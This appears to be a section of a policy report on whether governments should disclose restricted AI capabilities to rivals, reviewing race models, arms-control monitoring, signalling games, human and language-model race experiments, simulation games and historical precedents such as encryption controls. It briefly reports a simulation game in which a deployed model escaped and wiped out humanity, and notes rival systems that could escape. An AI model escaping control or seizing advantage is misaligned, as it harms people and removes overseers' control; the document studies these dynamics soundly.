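The restriction game takes for granted that each state knows what the other has. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied what happens when that knowledge varies. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI system, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. The model has four main quantities:

- capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and μ for each team;
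- safety, *s*, which each team chooses between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety);
- enmity, *e*, also between 0 and 1, which measures how much a team minds losing;
- μ itself, which is high when skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the system first. The system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. When enmity, *e*, is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

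Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: (1) no team knows any team's capability, including its own, (2) each team knows only its own, and (3) every team knows every team's. A government that has already tested its models can hardly be in the first condition. If it discloses its test results, it moves the race from the second condition towards the third.

With public knowledge, the leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would then be its payoff. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when

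*s* = Δ/*e*

so this is the leader's choice, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. If the lead is 0.6, the chance of disaster falls to 25%.

The formulas in the paper give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
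|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first two rows, each increase in knowledge makes disaster more likely. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, so the winner is usually a risk-taker only if both teams are weak. When teams know both capabilities, even two strong teams take risks if their capabilities are close. But in the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

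These are averages over every possible pair of teams, but a government deciding whether to disclose faces a particular rival. Suppose enmity is 1, μ is 2 and the leader's capability is 1.8. A leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster. If both sides learn each other's capability and the rival's is 1.6, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the rival's is 0.3, the leader chooses complete safety. The chance of disaster is the same with or without disclosure when the rival is half as capable as the leader. The case for telling therefore depends on the leader being far ahead, but the model gives no way to convert a lag of four or nine months into a value of Δ.

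Lower enmity also helps. Bova and colleagues show that if competitors pledge part of the prize to causes they all value, the effect in the model is the same as if they minded losing less. Suppose each pledges half the prize and regards the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.8 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5, and a leader ahead by 0.2 raises its safety from 0.25 to 0.4.

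The danger depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins a single, final race, which fits 2026 badly. GPT-5.5 reached about the level of Mythos Preview within weeks, and neither release ended the competition. The disasters in the formal model also come from careless development, whereas governments restricted AI models in 2026 mainly because they feared misuse. The trade-off between speed and safety is realistic, though, as OpenAI showed when it slowed work on GPT-6 Astra. Disclosing a finished AI model could still affect how carefully a rival builds its next one.

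### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the best score always wins. In their version, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*md*))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the race's "decisiveness". With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. At very high values the model turns into the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

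In the model, moving from private to public knowledge has two opposite effects. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they discover they are close. Public knowledge is safer when decisiveness is low, but it can be more dangerous when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two once decisiveness passes 6. As decisiveness approaches zero, no state takes any risk, because cutting corners hardly improves its chance of winning.

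Luck makes public knowledge safer because it weakens the temptation to cut safety in a close race. If two equally matched states know that the result depends partly on luck, each gains very little from a small cut, and both become more careful. With private knowledge, a state that knows it is weak still has a reason to gamble, and a bit more luck changes its plans much less.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if two rival states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Under those conditions, a leader has less to fear from revealing its lead.

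Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a version in which the loser's precautions affect the outcome, as they would if both states tested dangerous systems during the race. The more those precautions matter, the higher the risk, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. This version is closer to limited-access AI, since the state in second place also has powerful systems that can escape or be stolen.

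It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and researchers know what to do next, which seems to describe recent AI development. But developers have overtaken one another repeatedly, so a developer that loses one round can still catch up. If AI systems begin to greatly speed up AI research, a small lead could grow into a lasting one, and decisiveness would rise. Governments that want to exchange information about capabilities would therefore do better to start before that happens.

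The biggest gap in both race models is that the states don't choose what to disclose, because the modeller sets what each one knows. In practice, a government might disclose only when it was comfortably ahead, and its rival would then take silence as a sign of a close race. Both models also leave out copying, although detailed disclosures could help the state that is behind catch up.

### Watching a rival over time

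In these race models, each state makes one choice and can't react to what the other does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or institutions, rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than racing. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, but while it is above, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

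Both firms may race, or both may "pace", advancing only as fast as safety does. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single number, the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms race, because the risk is too small to justify giving up the profits. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. Between these limits, either pattern can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

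Next they suppose that a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed lag, *L*, until it deploys the system. Between the two limits, pacing depends on each firm's threat to race from then on if it sees that the other has sped up. A firm that secretly races goes unnoticed until the lag ends, and by then it has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps. If the lag is too long, a firm gains by cheating, and pacing collapses.

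The formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can continue. The figures below use a discount rate of 3 and the same hazard at every distance above the threshold.

| Hazard from racing | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing impossible at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Pacing possible at any lag |

The model's unit of time has no fixed length in months, so only the pattern of its results matters. Openness about internal systems doesn't help if the firms hardly fear a disaster, and pacing doesn't require it if they fear one enough. At intermediate levels of fear, openness can determine whether pacing happens, and a small increase in fear lets the firms tolerate a much longer lag.

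This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice* because the rivals learn different things in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a state learns how close its rival is and has one move to exploit that. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns whether its rival has kept to a safe speed and can respond if it hasn't. A single announcement that a powerful system exists is closer to the first kind of information. Regular reports on what a developer is building would provide the second, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators based inside the company as one way to produce them.

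The result depends on the rival's ability to see what happened and respond. In AI there is clearly a lag before a rival can do so, since Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement. If a company or state never deploys a system, the lag has no end date. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is deployed. But a company can use a hidden system to speed up its research, which makes cheating more attractive than in the model, so the longest tolerable lag is probably shorter than their formula suggests. Experiments can test whether people carry out threats to race.

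### What monitoring gives away

To shorten the lag, a state has to let its rival inspect it, and the rival may see more than it needs to. Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state can arm in secret, and the other can respond with its own build-up or an attack. Both would save money and avoid a conflict if the first agreed not to arm and the second rewarded it.

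An agreement has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must make cheating likely enough to come to light that the first state isn't tempted. It must also not reveal so many weaknesses that the second state would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the first state keeps its word if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches one that hasn't succeeded yet. *S* is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from getting the weapon compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying.

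With the invented values λ = 0.1, *S* = 10, *k* = 1 and *G* = 60, monitoring has to catch at least 44% of attempts. If the weapon becomes more valuable and *G* rises to 80, monitoring has to catch at least 67%. Suppose that any inspection that catches more than 60% would also show the inspectors how to win a war. An agreement is then possible when *G* is 60, with monitoring that catches between 44% and 60% of attempts, but when *G* is 80 there is no level of monitoring that both sides can accept.

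Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could open everything to inspection. Mistrust alone therefore doesn't prevent agreements in their model. The obstacle is that evidence of compliance also reveals other secrets. They find signs of this problem in Iraq, between the world wars, and during the Cold War.

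The problem is worst when the forbidden activity looks like ordinary business and takes place next to other secrets. Both are true of limited-access AI, so this is probably the assumption in these models that fits AI best. The same data centre may serve chatbot customers, train the next model and run military software. An inspector who checks what an unreleased model can do may also learn about the company's methods or how it guards the weights.

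This trade-off applies much less to announcements and published test results, which don't require letting outsiders into a facility. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the trade-off to monitoring computing power, and adds that a leader who expects a lasting monopoly has no incentive to accept monitoring.

### Revealing a capability in order to deter

A state may also reveal a capability to frighten its rival. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Green and Long, considers secret military capabilities in long peacetime competitions. Revealing one can bring political advantages by impressing the rival, but it also lets the rival prepare, which may make the capability useless in a war. Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and if the rival may be unable to counter it. The first condition makes sense because a state with a replacement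 loses less when a rival neutralises the original.

Their argument has no equations, but *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (Paarporn and Brown, 2022) models the deterrence part mathematically. One player has either a large or a small stock of resources and can send its rival a signal about which it has. The rival then decides how much to spend competing for a set of prizes.

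For example, suppose the first player's strength is 1.2 or 0.5, with equal odds, the prizes are worth 1 in total, and each unit of strength lowers the rival's payoff by 0.5. The rival gives up if it expects to face a strength of at least 1. Without a signal, it expects 0.85 and competes. If the first player always tells the truth, the rival gives up half the time. The best policy is to announce "strong" whenever that is true and also 40% of the time when it is false. A rival that hears this announcement puts the chance of real strength at 71% and expects a strength of exactly 1, so it gives up. This happens 70% of the time.

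The example depends on the first player committing to a fixed rate of bluffing that the rival knows, which governments can't do. A rival learns nothing from a boast it expects a government to make regardless of the truth. Outside testing can make an announcement more informative.

Green and Long's conditions favor revealing some parts of a cyber capability and hiding others. A list of unfixed software flaws is a poor candidate for revealing because the rival can patch them. A model that keeps finding new flaws is a better candidate because, if the rival fixes some, the owner can run the model again to look for others. Their argument therefore supports revealing that such a model exists, and perhaps how well it scores, while hiding the flaws and the methods.

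The case for disclosure is weaker if the rival can soon build its own model. Deterrence works in Paarporn and Brown's game because the rival gives up, but a rival that expects to catch up within a year may decide to spend more. The rival could also learn from the announcement which abilities to pursue. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence*, an exchange about Green and Long's article. The choice of whether to disclose arises mainly for systems that a government holds in secret.

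### Reassuring a rival from a position of strength

A rival that expects the leader in AI to become overwhelmingly powerful may attack while it still can. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could prevent this by showing that it would not use powerful AI to destroy another country's sovereignty. In the worst case, the leader would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lasting ability to get its way through every kind of power. Patell and Guest doubt that AI can provide this advantage, but a rival may still act out of fear that it will.

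A promise is easy to make, so an aggressive state would make it too. The usual remedy is a costly signal, which a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to fund. Patell and Guest find that the most familiar kind fails when a state is close to a decisive lead. Suppose that avoiding an attack is worth 10 to a restrained state. An aggressive state also gains 10, and it expects another 50 from crushing its rival later. The restrained state would spend up to 10 on a signal, such as a large public programme, but the aggressive state would spend up to 60 and could therefore copy it. Spreading the payments over future years does not solve the problem.

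A better signal penalizes a state only if it breaks its word. In this example the penalty would have to exceed 50. A damaged reputation may not be enough, because a state with a decisive advantage might stop caring what others think of it. Patell and Guest consider having the United States put valuable assets in escrow and recover them only if it kept its promise. That makes the penalty more concrete, but the assets would still have to be worth more than world domination. The commitment would also have to survive changes of government, since a rival that trusts today's president may not trust the next.

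The alternative is to make aggression impossible, for example by building AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities or reliably refuse to use them. Developers can't yet guarantee such refusals, and a system good at ordinary science could still help invent weapons.

These conclusions depend on how large an advantage is at stake. Today's limited-access systems give a lead that lasts months, and their owners still need trade and allies, so ordinary penalties should matter more than in Patell and Guest's hardest case. Their argument also gives more reason for hope when the rival is uncertain. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 50% chance that it would then use it aggressively. Together, these put the danger at 10%. If American restraint halves the chance of aggressive use, the danger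 falls to 5%, which might be low enough to prevent an attack even though the rival is far from fully reassured.

Actions can also raise that figure. If a rival believes reports that the National Security Agency used Mythos for offensive operations, an American statement that restricted models are for defence will not reassure it much. Disclosing one restricted system also does not rule out a stronger one elsewhere. To trust a guarantee about what American AI systems can do, the rival would need to check the systems it knows about and confirm that there are no others. The second check is especially intrusive, since it could mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

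## Experiments and simulation games on AI races

In the formal race models, a state that learns it is behind chooses its best response. Real people might copy their rival instead, or stick with whatever they did first. Researchers have studied this in a paid experiment with simple rules, and in simulation games in which experts act as governments and companies for a few hours.

### A race for a £2 prize

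Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The average race lasted 9.6 rounds.

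Unsafe development also earned players more points immediately. Each player earned 1 point in a round if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6. The player who had gone furthest by the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split this bonus.

At the end of the race, only the winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of a setback.

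These rules put even careful players under a lot of pressure. The table gives a player's average points in a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe.

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single Unsafe round breaks the tie and wins the whole prize. Even under the 90% maximum, playing one Unsafe round earns much more than playing none, unless the opponent also plays one.

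After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time under the 10% maximum and 56% under the 60% and 90% maximums. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices.

### How much falling behind mattered

The evidence about race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effect only after their main predictions had failed. In their fullest analysis, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 57%. A one-step gap is fairly large, since it takes two rounds in which one player chooses Unsafe and the other chooses Safe. The result is barely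 statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (*p* = 0.113).

The effect also depends on what the players had just done. Adding up the published coefficients gives four different answers:

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | +34% |
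| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | +8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | −16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | −19% |

The last three figures combine several uncertain estimates, and the true effects could be zero. They don't support a general rule that people take more risks when they fall behind. Any effect seems to be among players who had been careful until then.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's next choice. If a player had just chosen Safe, seeing the rival choose Unsafe raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by 83%, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%. In a second analysis, which accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the increase was about 33% and only marginally significant.

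Telling a laggard how far behind it is might therefore lead it to take some risks, but what it learns about the leader's behaviour may matter more. If governments behaved like these players, a leader that disclosed its test results would do well to disclose something about its safeguards too, to show that it was being careful.

The experiment can't confirm this, because every player could always see both sides' previous choices, points, accumulated risk and progress. There was no comparison group with the rival's progress hidden, so the results don't show whether knowing the state of the race made players more reckless.

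The stakes were also tiny, with the bonus for the whole session capped at £5. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both countries. A government might be much more careful with its citizens' lives than these players were with £2, but it might also feel far more pressure to win. So it is unclear whether the experiment overstates or understates how much risk a government would take.

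### Language models in the same race

A team that included both experimenters then gave the game to AI models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the first five rounds played by seven commercial language models with those played by the 340 people. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

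GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but players with similar averages can play very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven recurring patterns, and people's races covered all eleven. GPT-5-nano played 95% of its races in just three patterns, and Claude Opus 5 used only two. The choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5 depended mostly on what the opponent had just done, while GPT-5-nano responded more to the gap between the players and two of the Gemini models to the maximum risk.

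In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% of the time when it was last. This pattern resembles a fear of falling behind, but it reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as very tolerant of risk. The model then chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

A model can also make plausible moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game much better, although several are small, cheap versions and stronger models have come out since.

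*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which put language models into simulated nuclear crises between fictional states, also reports systematic differences between models. These results suggest that if a government asked a model, rather than China experts, how Beijing would react to a disclosure, the answer would depend heavily on which model it asked and how it worded the question.

### Secrecy and theft in Intelligence Rising

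The experiment left out spying, sabotage and broken promises, all of which occur in Intelligence Rising, a game about the future of AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran the game 43 times over four years. Two teams play states and two play companies. They can act in secret and can even hide an entire AI project.

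These games illustrate the dangers of both disclosing and concealing AI projects. Hidden state projects could produce shocks late in the game, when other teams had little time to respond, which is a reason to disclose a project's existence early. But teams also stole model weights, and runners-up sometimes attacked the leader. A team that announces a powerful system tells its rivals that it has something worth stealing, and perhaps that they are running out of time to stop that team. Teams also defected from agreements, so a promise not to exploit a disclosure would have offered little protection.

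It is hard to tell from the games which danger is greater, because the facilitators reported patterns they noticed but did not compare matched games with and without secrecy. The rules also influence the endings, since a hidden project can cause a late shock only if the designers let teams hide projects and allow those projects to succeed.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers raced towards artificial general intelligence, which can do almost any task better than a person. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. No team was funding safety research. In the end, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped and wiped out humanity.

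TIME notes that the game's rules assume that extremely powerful AI is coming soon and is likely to be dangerous. Gruetzemacher, who moderated, hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". A game designed to teach that lesson is poor evidence for it. The game is more useful for finding moves a planner might overlook, such as a runner-up attacking because it has learned it is losing.

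### Exercises for officials

Think tanks have also asked people with policy experience to respond to news about a rival's AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, in which players advised the US president. They first saw intelligence reports that China's leadership had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had passed a performance threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

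Players responded to the same news with opposite recommendations. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought that whoever got AGI first would gain a lasting advantage also favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. The effect of a disclosure may therefore depend on which advisers the rival's leader listens to, and the disclosing government can't choose them.

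Players also had to decide whether to believe the technical claims, and they wanted the US government to be able to assess such claims quickly. This suggests that an announcement no one could check could start an argument about whether it was true while the other side continued its project.

This exercise is fairly close to the situation of a government that learns about a rival's AI, but the news about China concerned a plan rather than a working system, and it came from American spies. An announcement from Beijing might have seemed more reassuring, or more like a bluff. The players also never had to decide whether to tell China about the American company's system.

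RAND has run many more exercises of this type. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year or so, each lasting about two hours, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts its total in the hundreds. The published exercises mostly ask players to manage a crisis:

- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, a later report in the same series, describe ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials. An AI-generated virus had escaped and caused a pandemic, and several states were racing to get similar weapons.
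- Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet members facing a crisis that AI had helped to cause.
- CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a Canadian think tank, came out of a full-day exercise in spring 2025 that the Canadian government co-hosted.

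None of these accounts describes an exercise focused on whether a state should reveal its own AI capability to a rival, though the White House may have run one. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that from 2022 officials met in the Situation Room to plan for AGI and played possible American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not reveal how the exercises ended.

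Using real officials helps, because they know what a cabinet can decide and how long it takes. But players in a two-hour exercise can recommend an understanding with China without having to get it through Congress, or sabotage without having to deal with the retaliation. According to Girven, RAND treats its exercises as preparation, not prediction. The most important unknown in an American decision about disclosure is how Chinese officials would react, and American players advising an American president can't show that.

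### Testing disclosure directly

None of these studies varied disclosure by running the same race with the rival's progress visible to some players and hidden from others. Fernández Domingos and Han could hide the rival's progress from a third of their pairs, show it to another third, and let the remaining players choose in each round whether to reveal their own. Comparing the first two groups would show whether seeing a rival's progress makes people more reckless. The third group would show when players choose to reveal their progress and how their rivals interpret silence. Participant payments would be cheap, since 340 people earning at most £7 each would receive no more than £2,380 in total.

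The setback should also hurt both players in some of the races, since shared danger is a large part of the argument for telling a rival anything. RAND could similarly vary its exercise by having some groups learn of the Chinese project from spies and others from a Chinese announcement that includes test results. A few sessions wouldn't produce reliable statistics, but they might show whether officials find an announcement more reassuring than a report from spies.

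## What earlier dangerous technologies show about restriction and disclosure

Long before frontier AI, governments had to decide who could have a dangerous technology and what to tell their rivals about it. Unlike choices made in a two-hour exercise, their decisions had real consequences. But each case happened only once, so nobody knows how another policy would have turned out, and none of these technologies spreads in quite the same way as an AI model.

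### Encryption and the published threshold

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States long treated it as a munition, because terrorists, criminals and hostile armies could use it to hide their messages. *Encryption Export Controls* (Grimmett, 2001) describes the export rules of the 1990s, which depended largely on key length in bits.

Key length was an unusually convenient threshold for controlling encryption exports. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so guessing a 56-bit key may take 65,536 times as many attempts as guessing a 40-bit key. An exporter could read the key length in a product's specification and know roughly which rule applied. AI has no equivalent, because training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

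| Date | What American companies could generally export |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 40-bit products, and some 56-bit software for banks and US-controlled subsidiaries |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products, if the maker promised to develop "key recovery" within two years |
| 1998 | 56-bit products to nearly every country after one review, without that promise |
| January 2000 | Any key length, to non-government users in all but seven countries, after a technical review |

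The threshold rose because stronger encryption was already available abroad. By 1999 industry witnesses were telling Congress that 128 bits was the worldwide standard. Software companies complained that they couldn't sensibly make one product for Americans and a weaker one for foreigners, who could buy strong encryption elsewhere. The evidence for lost sales was mixed. An official study in 1996 found that the controls had cut American companies' market share in 14 countries but had little or no effect in seven others. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how industry and privacy groups pressed Congress for looser rules. The Clinton administration opposed the resulting bills but then relaxed the controls itself.

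The promise of key recovery in the 1996 rules was an attempted compromise that would have let a third party unlock a user's data for the police. Businesses and privacy groups objected to the government's role in deciding who would hold the spare keys, and the administration dropped the requirement in 1998. A rule that lets a developer release a dangerous AI model only with safeguards has a similar structure but is easier to defend, because key recovery made the product less secure for honest customers.

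A federal appeals panel also ruled against the controls in May 1999, in a case brought by a plaintiff named Bernstein, who wanted to publish encryption source code. The panel treated source code as speech and held that the licensing rules restrained it unlawfully, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules in 2000 before the rehearing, so the case did not settle whether the controls were lawful. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech, since people don't read them to exchange ideas. The objection to unlimited discretion applies at least as well to Lutnick's letter of 12 June.

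The government had a case for keeping some controls on encryption. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) argued that a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption, and that most countries able to make sophisticated products were friendly. But the bureau admitted that software moving over the internet was hard to detect, and that the rules were harder to enforce on open-source products than on proprietary ones. It refused only 9 of 1,094 licence applications in fiscal year 2000, although it returned another 243 without a decision.

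Foreign competition is already a problem for restrictions on AI models below the frontier. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. A fixed threshold would soon restrict American models that have close Chinese substitutes. A new frontier model, however, may have no substitute for some months, which was rarely true of strong encryption. The encryption precedent is therefore a much stronger argument against a permanent threshold than against a short restriction.

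ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom, the committee through which Western allies limited high-technology sales to the Soviet bloc, basically worked. CoCom dealt largely with equipment, which customs officers can stop at a border, so it is a better precedent for controls on AI chips than for controls on model weights. Just Security also argues that export control rules were written for single transfers between known parties, whereas an AI model can continuously produce new technical information for anonymous users.

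The history is also a reason to watch the National Security Agency's role in setting thresholds. In the 1970s, IBM had a cipher with a 128-bit key, which it reportedly cut to 56 bits after discussions with the NSA, before the cipher became the federal standard. Critics suspected that the agency wanted a cipher it could still break. The agency may have a similar conflict of interest over AI models.

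### Atomic secrecy and its cost among allies

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all data about atomic weapons and the production of their materials secret unless a new commission decided that publishing it was safe. Even a physicist's new idea was secret as soon as he had it, and lawyers later called such information "born secret".

The weapon's existence and general principles were already public when the law passed. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government had published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that explained roughly how the bomb worked but withheld the details needed to build one. The report also showed scientists what they could discuss.

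The American monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. In July the CIA had put the most probable date at mid-1953. Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on important designs before the Act existed, so the law could not have prevented this. But the CIA's mistake is relevant to estimates of an AI lead, because a government that doesn't know what a rival has stolen will tend to overestimate its lead. Theft would also help a rival more today, because the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas a thief with a model's weights needs only a small cluster of chips.

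The Act also shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the American bomb. Britain decided in 1947 to build its own and tested it in 1952, and Congress did not restore close cooperation until 1958. The restriction was meant to keep a secret from Moscow, but it also led an ally to spend years duplicating American work. Most allies cut off from a frontier AI model could not build their own, but they could turn to Chinese models.

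Secrecy by default suited a field where the government owned the main facilities and the technology had few civilian users. Applied to AI, it could require private companies with millions of customers to keep their everyday work secret.

### Software flaws that governments keep secret

When the NSA finds a flaw in a popular program, it can tell the maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw for spying. The US government chooses between the two through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. By then, the government had lost control of classified hacking tools, and attackers had used them around the world (The Washington Times, 2017).

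An agency that finds a new flaw sends it to a secretariat at the NSA, which alerts the other agencies. They have five business days to accept or object to the finder's recommendation. If the agencies can't settle a disagreement, a review board votes. Its members include the CIA and the Pentagon, but also the Treasury, the State Department and the Commerce Department. An agency that loses the vote can appeal. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year.

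The White House statement that Sauter (2017) reproduced in *Document* lists four groups of interests to weigh when deciding whether to disclose a software flaw. The first is defence, which covers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do and whether a fix is likely to reach users. The others are the flaw's value for intelligence and police work, the commercial consequences, and relations with other countries.

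The VEP spreads the decision more widely than Executive Order 14409 does for AI, but it is only a policy. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quoted a critic who warned that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* reports that loopholes keep some flaws out of the review, and that the intelligence agencies had published only one of the yearly summaries due since 2018.

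That summary, the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, puts the number of flaws disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year at 39. Officials had kept ten of those secret in earlier years and then reconsidered, so repeat reviews do sometimes change the result. The office did not know how many of the 39 the makers had fixed. It also didn't publish the number kept secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the process favours disclosure.

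AI can find software flaws on a much larger scale. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* cites Anthropic's figure of more than ten thousand flaws that Project Glasswing's partners had found in their own software by 22 May, about six weeks after the project launched. Private companies don't have to submit the flaws they find to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), but an intelligence agency with a similar model would. If it found 1,000 flaws in a month and ten agencies each spent an hour on every one, the reviews would take 10,000 hours, or about 60 people working full-time for a month.

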